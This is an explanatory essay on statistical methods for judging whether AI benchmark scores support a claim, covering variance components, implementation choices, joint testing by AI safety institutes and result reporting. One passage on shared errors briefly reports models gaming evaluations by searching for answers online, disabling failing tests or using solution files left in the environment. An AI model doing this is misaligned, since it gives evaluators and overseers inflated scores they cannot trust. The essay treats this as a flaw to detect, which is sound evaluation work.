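In the main study, the type of scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the benchmark accounts for 15.1%. The scaffold's share is small despite a loss of 7.3 points because it is a share of the variance in single responses, each of which is either safe or unsafe. At an average rate of about 74%, a single response has a variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four average rates for the scaffolds have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of 0.19. A loss of 7.3 points would still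 produce one extra unsafe response in about every 14.

The 0.5% also excludes effects that differ between models, which are counted as interactions. Sycophancy is the clearest example. The table shows the percentage of responses that were not sycophantic.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
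| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Opus leads Llama 4 by 38 points with direct answers and by 2.4 with map-reduce, but the average for these two models alone is 30% with direct answers and 31% with map-reduce. A developer who relied on that average would expect almost no change for either model. The scaffold's main effect would account for about 0.01% of the variance in the two models' responses, and the interaction between model and scaffold for nearly 4%, almost as much as the difference between the models' overall averages (about 5%).

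Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote. Some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning or opinions. Opus wrote such sub-questions for about half of the items, and its rate of non-sycophantic answers was 18.7% on those items and 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4 wrote them for about a quarter, with rates of 12.4% and 35.8%. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the items that prompted the repetition may have been harder to begin with, so the analysis suggests a cause but does not establish one.

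The 0.5% also depends on the tasks. Most of these items are short questions that a model can answer without a scaffold, but a model needs one to repair software. The low figure is therefore compatible with the large scaffold effects on agent benchmarks.

Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite safety score on these four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A coefficient of 0.251 would mean that only a quarter of the variance in observed composite scores reflects stable differences, but the interval is wide enough to include both a score that carries no information about those differences and one reliable enough for many purposes. A standard formula for six models and four benchmarks gives almost the same interval, 0 to 0.88, around the same estimate, so such a small sample would be expected to produce an interval this wide.

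Gringras concludes that this composite shouldn't decide whether a company deploys a model. That is reasonable, since nobody has shown the composite to be reliable, but the result doesn't show that it is unreliable. Testing more models would narrow the interval but might not raise the coefficient, because bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal may be separate properties on which models rank differently. In that case, a low coefficient would be accurate, and a developer would learn more from four separate scores.

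## How to judge whether a score supports a claim

Suppose a developer claims that model A reasons better than model B, citing A's 6-point lead on a reasoning benchmark. Both models answered the same 500 items under one implementation. An evaluator can use the steps below to decide whether the result supports the claim.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim | A broad word such as "reasoning" hides which results would count against it |
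| 2. Name the object of measurement and the universe of generalization | The scores come from models in scaffolds, but the claim is about the models alone |
| 3. Sort implementation choices into fixed, varied and construct-changing | A bug passes for legitimate variation, or one average combines two abilities |
| 4. Run a small crossed pilot | The implementations are near-copies, or an unnoticed setting differs between models |
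| 5. Estimate the variance components | Too few implementations give a rough estimate, and a zero looks like proof of no effect |
| 6. Plan the full design | The budget goes on more items although most of the error comes from implementations |
| 7. Look for evidence outside the benchmark | The outside measure reflects something other than the claim |
| 8. Report what stayed fixed | Readers apply the result to settings that nobody tested |

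### Stating the claim

A testable version of the announcement is that model A would answer more questions of this kind correctly than model B, on average over every implementation the evaluator would accept as a fair test. The objects of measurement are the two models, and the universe of generalization covers both questions and implementations. If the developer is instead comparing two products, each with its own prompt and tools, they should state that in the claim.

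*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, formalises the choice of universe for the questions. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the estimate of generalized accuracy includes uncertainty from the choice of questions.

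Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this method gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Neither kind of accuracy covers changes to the prompt or grader, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the claim is about one implementation or many.

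### Sorting the implementation choices

The evaluator should first repair any bugs. They should then keep fixed the implementation choices that the claim names, and vary those that a fair evaluator could have made differently, such as the wording of the instructions. Choices that change the construct need separate scores.

In late 2024, a testing exercise by government AI safety institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore showed how hard it can be to tell a bug from a legitimate choice. All three tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, as described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The SQuAD scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall.

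| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K with eight worked examples that included written reasoning, but their first results spanned 6.5 points. They shared code and outputs, and traced the gap to differences in answer extraction and token limits. If the first three results had been treated as equally acceptable, the standard deviation across implementations would have been 3.4 points, compared with 0.9 after debugging.

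The gap on SQuAD 2.0 arose because the US institute had deliberately spent extra time optimizing its prompt, so debugging could not close it. For a claim about what the model can do with a carefully prepared prompt, the other two scores are probably too low. The US score is probably too high for a claim about users who give basic instructions. Because the institutes tested only one model, they also couldn't tell whether the US prompt would have raised every model's score equally or changed the models' ranking.

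The three institutes ran the test for what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Using the same grader prevents one model from getting a more lenient judge, but the grader could still favour one model's style. The guidance therefore recommends comparing LLM judges' scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

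Searching for the best prompt also uses up items. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final test. If the evaluator keeps 125 of the 500 items for the final test, the standard error of the difference between A and B under one fixed implementation rises from 2.2 to 4.4 points, using the components from the earlier worked case. A 6-point lead would then be inconclusive even for that implementation.

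### Running the pilot and estimating the components

A crossed pilot with ten models, 50 items and eight implementations requires 4,000 calls. If the true model × implementation component is 0.006, as in the worked case, the sampling formula given earlier puts the standard error of its estimate at about 0.0014. A pilot with only A and B would need 800 calls, but the standard error would be 0.0042, so the estimate could easily be negligible or twice the true value.

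A later joint test shows other ways a pilot can mislead. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two anonymous open models on cybersecurity tasks. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed some settings, one at a time.

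Most changes had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and both models succeeded much less often on Cybench than on InterCode. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. This apparent interaction between model and temperature may be due to other settings, because the models also differed in top-p and top-k, which limit the tokens a model can choose from. The stricter limits on one model may have reduced the effect of raising its temperature.

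Removing the Python tool had no significant effect either, but this doesn't show that agents can do without tools. Python remained installed, so the agents could still run it with their command tools. Removing both kinds of tool might have had a much larger effect, but evaluators can't detect that by changing one setting at a time.

In the experiment, doubling the token limit barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had reached the original limit on about 81% of its failed attempts. Those failures suggested that it needed more tokens, and transcripts alone would not have settled whether it did.

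After the pilot, the evaluator can estimate the components from mean squares or with a mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects. Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model in which each question's difficulty is a random effect. This model belongs to the same family as the logistic model described earlier. They applied it to 22 LLMs on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In NIST's comparison on GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data.

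The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, results varied more between questions but were more consistent on each question. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions on the penguin task and from repeating runs on the logic task.

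To study implementations, the evaluator has to add random effects for the implementation and its interactions with models and questions, which requires data from several implementations.

### What the six-point lead supports

The table uses the components from the worked case to show what the evaluator could conclude from a 6-point lead under different designs. In the split designs, the evaluator divides the 500 items among the implementations, and both models answer a given item under the same implementation.

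| Design and claim | Calls per model | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One implementation, claim about that implementation | 500 | 2.2 | 1.7 to 10.3 |
| One implementation, claim about all acceptable ones | 500 | 11.2 | −15.9 to 27.9 |
| All items under 4 implementations | 2,000 | 5.7 | −5.1 to 17.1 |
| All items under 16 implementations | 8,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 to 11.9 |
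| Items split among 16 implementations | 500 | 3.5 | −0.9 to 12.9 |
| Items split among 50 implementations | 500 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 11.3 |

For all items under *n* implementations, the standard error is

√[2 × (0.030/500 + 0.006/*n* + 0.090/(500*n*))].

With one implementation, the developer's announcement has very little support, because B could easily be the better model on average. A 6-point lead is still not significant with four implementations, and is only just significant with sixteen.

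Each interval applies only if the average lead stays at 6 points, but the other implementations could favour B. The evaluator should therefore choose the number of implementations in advance, rather than add more until the interval excludes zero.

The result for sixteen implementations also depends on how well the pilot measured the interaction component. With ten models, the pilot gives a 95% range of roughly 0.003 to 0.009. Over that range, the standard error with sixteen implementations is about 2.4 to 3.5 points, so the lead may or may not be significant. With one implementation, the standard error is about 8 to 13 points, and the lead is inconclusive over the whole range.

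The scores would support the claim that A answers more questions of this kind correctly than B when using the original prompt, answer format and scoring script. They would also support a claim about benchmark accuracy limited to this implementation and these 500 questions, with a standard error of at most 1.9 points. These claims are enough for a company that plans to use exactly this implementation, but are of limited use to anyone else.

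Splitting the 500 items among sixteen implementations takes no more model calls than the original test and reduces the standard error from 11.2 to 3.5 points. Running all 500 items under all sixteen takes sixteen times as many calls and reduces the error only a little further, to 3.0. Either way, the evaluator needs sixteen implementations that differ in meaningful ways and still measure the same construct, and these may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

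### Errors that every implementation shares

A lead that holds under sixteen implementations may still not come from the ability being tested. Suppose 90 of the 500 questions appeared in A's training data, and A would otherwise have missed 30 of them. If training on those questions lets A answer the 30 correctly under every prompt, contamination adds 6 percentage points to its score. Because this advantage doesn't change with the implementation, the variance analysis counts it as part of the real difference between the models. Testing both models on questions written after A's training ended could reveal the advantage.

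Averaging scores across scaffolds may also fail to remove the effect of shortcuts in the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples of models searching for benchmark answers online, disabling failing tests or finding solution files left in the test environment. If every scaffold gives access to the same solution file, all of them can produce the same inflated score. The fix is to remove the file rather than add another scaffold with access to it.

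*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an extreme case from a study of agent benchmarks, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Evaluators can check for this flaw by running an agent that takes no action. Changing the prompt or averaging over several judges would not reveal that the tasks reward inaction.

Some agent tests use a language model to play the customer. A study that Caban cites found that changing this model shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 points. Even if judges who read the same simulated conversations agree perfectly on whether the agent succeeded, their agreement doesn't show that real customers would behave like the simulated ones.

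Caban tries to combine such problems by multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the judging. If these kept 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", the whole test would keep 42%. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and it is hard to use for more than illustration because nobody has a general way to measure validity as a percentage, and errors at different stages can overlap or cancel. The examples of particular flaws are more useful because an evaluator can check for each one.

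Missing content is harder to detect from scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents could carry out 12 realistic workflows without leaking data. Agents sometimes completed the task but mishandled the data. A benchmark that records only task completion would count those runs as successes, whichever scaffold was used. To measure whether an agent is safe to use, the evaluator also has to score how the agent handles data.

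### Evidence from outside the benchmark

An outside criterion can reveal errors that a benchmark's implementations share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 LLMs transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching and learning. They compared the models' ratings with two outside criteria: ratings by trained experts who had watched the same lessons on video, and value-added scores, which estimate how much each teacher raised students' achievement over the year after allowing for earlier results and other differences between students.

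The models' ratings were more strongly related to each other than to the experts' ratings. Models that agreed better with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying classes with larger learning gains, and some ratings were negatively related to those gains. Hardy and Kim then tried combining models, either by giving more weight to those that did well on tests of teaching knowledge or by keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the relation with learning worse.

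A short calculation shows how combining judges can do this. Suppose three judges' ratings each correlate at −0.10 with learning gains and at 0.50 with each other. Averaging the ratings removes some of the noise specific to each judge but keeps what they have in common. The correlation between the average and learning gains is

−0.10 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.50)/3] = −0.12.

The combined rating is more reliable and slightly more misleading. (These figures are invented.)

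Hardy and Kim also used generalizability theory to analyse the squared difference between each rating and the value-added score. They attribute only about 15% of the variation in this error to the choice of model or prompt. Much of the rest depended on the particular combination of model and transcript. The estimates are rough. The main effect of the prompt has a median share of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. These results give little reason to expect a better prompt to solve the problem, but they don't rule it out.

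The value-added scores are noisy, and they describe a teacher's whole year, while each model read part of one lesson. A model could also correctly judge how well a teacher responds to mistakes even if that skill doesn't predict test results. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using the models' ratings to identify teachers who raise achievement. The expert ratings are a better criterion for the narrower question of whether a model applied the rating scale correctly.

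Even when the benchmark and the outside study are sound, the evaluator may not be able to combine their conclusions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the prompt supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study of a search tool built on the model, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Together, these results don't establish that the lawyers' final memos are reliable. If the tool omits a controlling case from 20% of its drafts and the lawyers don't search for omissions, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

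Reynolds recommends specifying the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period at the end of one study and the start of the next. In the legal example, the object changes from a model to a search tool with human review, and the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations. Generalizability theory alone can't account for these changes, because neither study varied the features that differ between them. The firm could run a new study that covers both, or test the final memos directly.

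A chain of studies can fail to support a claim even when all five descriptions match. Suppose one study finds that system A, which has the higher benchmark score, produces 10 defective drafts per 100 and system B produces 30. Suppose also that another study finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defects in the two systems' drafts combined. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen if A's defects are harder to notice.

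| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Defects left if lawyers catch 90% from each system | 1 | 3 |
| Defects lawyers actually catch | 6 | 30 |
| Defects actually left | 4 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 36 of the 40 defects, so the average of 90% is correct. But applying that average to each system ranks A above B, even though B's final memos are better. The evaluator needs the catch rate for each system, or at least for each kind of defect.

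Testing the final memos directly would be more useful to the firm than extending the benchmark result. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local study supports the firm's decision without validating the benchmark. The study can justify using the tool for one kind of request, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

### Recording what stayed fixed

Readers can check how far a result extends only if they know its settings. For the 6-point lead, the evaluator should publish the interval from 1.7 to 10.3 together with the prompt, answer format, sampling settings and scoring code, and state that no one tested alternatives. In its guidance, the network also asks evaluators to record the model version, hosting service and exact code version. Evaluators should keep every input and output, including those of any LLM judge.

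Few published results come with this much information. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, has created a shared format for evaluation results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes its five parts: the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores, and optional records of individual answers. Software converts logs from common harnesses into this format. By May 2026, the public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

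Temperature appears in only 23% of records, averaged across 31 source formats, and the hosting platform in 27%. The format lets contributors leave these fields empty because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. The database also keeps conflicting scores, such as the two MMLU results for LLaMA-65B, along with the source of each.

Recording the settings is not always enough to reproduce a result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, using HELM's own recipes. On one benchmark, the rerun used entirely different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced actual answers, which scored low. They could identify these problems because HELM had published the individual answers as well as the averages.

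In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine results from this database with information about the benchmarks and flag what is missing. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting they considered necessary for a rerun. Some of the missing settings may be in papers or code that the database didn't capture. But for ordinary benchmarks they require only the temperature and the maximum answer length, so even a result that meets this requirement may not include its prompt.

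Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 52% of 181 groups of scores that several organisations had reported for the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. This suggests that readers should expect disagreements, though most published scores have no second result to compare. The 52% doesn't show how often any two evaluators would disagree, because the groups are not a random sample and the threshold ignores chance variation.

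### Costs and the case for one standard implementation

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database once would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents, failed attempts or human labelling. Few evaluators can afford to test every result under sixteen implementations, and the network does not specify what those with limited resources should do first. Narrowing the claim costs nothing. Reading a sample of failed answers costs little and can reveal the kind of fault that lowered Singapore's GSM8K score. Splitting the items among several implementations also adds little cost.

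A full pilot is most useful when its result could change a decision. If A led B by 30 points under one implementation, the lead would be significant even with a standard error of 11.2. If the two models were equally suitable for a low-risk task, choosing the slightly worse one might cost less than the pilot. A hospital or a regulator has more reason to pay for outside evidence, because a mistake could do more harm.

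For an evaluator who only wants to track change, one standard implementation can be the better choice. Suppose a developer tests each new version of a model on 500 items. If successive versions react to the prompt in similar ways, much of the interaction cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. With a correlation of ρ between their reactions, the standard error of the change is

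√[2 × 0.00024 + 2 × 0.006 × (1 − ρ)].

| Correlation between the versions' reactions | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 points |
| 0.9 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 2.2 points |

Choosing a new prompt for every version would add the prompts' average effects to the error. A fixed implementation is also cheaper and makes it easier to notice when a software update breaks something. The standardization paradox still applies, since the scores may be consistent but unrepresentative of other implementations. That matters less when the developer claims only that performance on this fixed test has changed.

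The correlation may fall when the models change. A standard that allows only a few tokens per answer could track one generation well and then penalise the next, if the new models need to write out their reasoning. Developers may also tune their models to the standard prompt, so that scores rise only on the test. Evaluators can detect both problems by occasionally running the test under several other implementations. If the standard has to change, the evaluator should test several old and new models under both versions before continuing the series. A single correction is enough if every score shifts by the same amount, but if the shift differs between models, the evaluator should start a new series.
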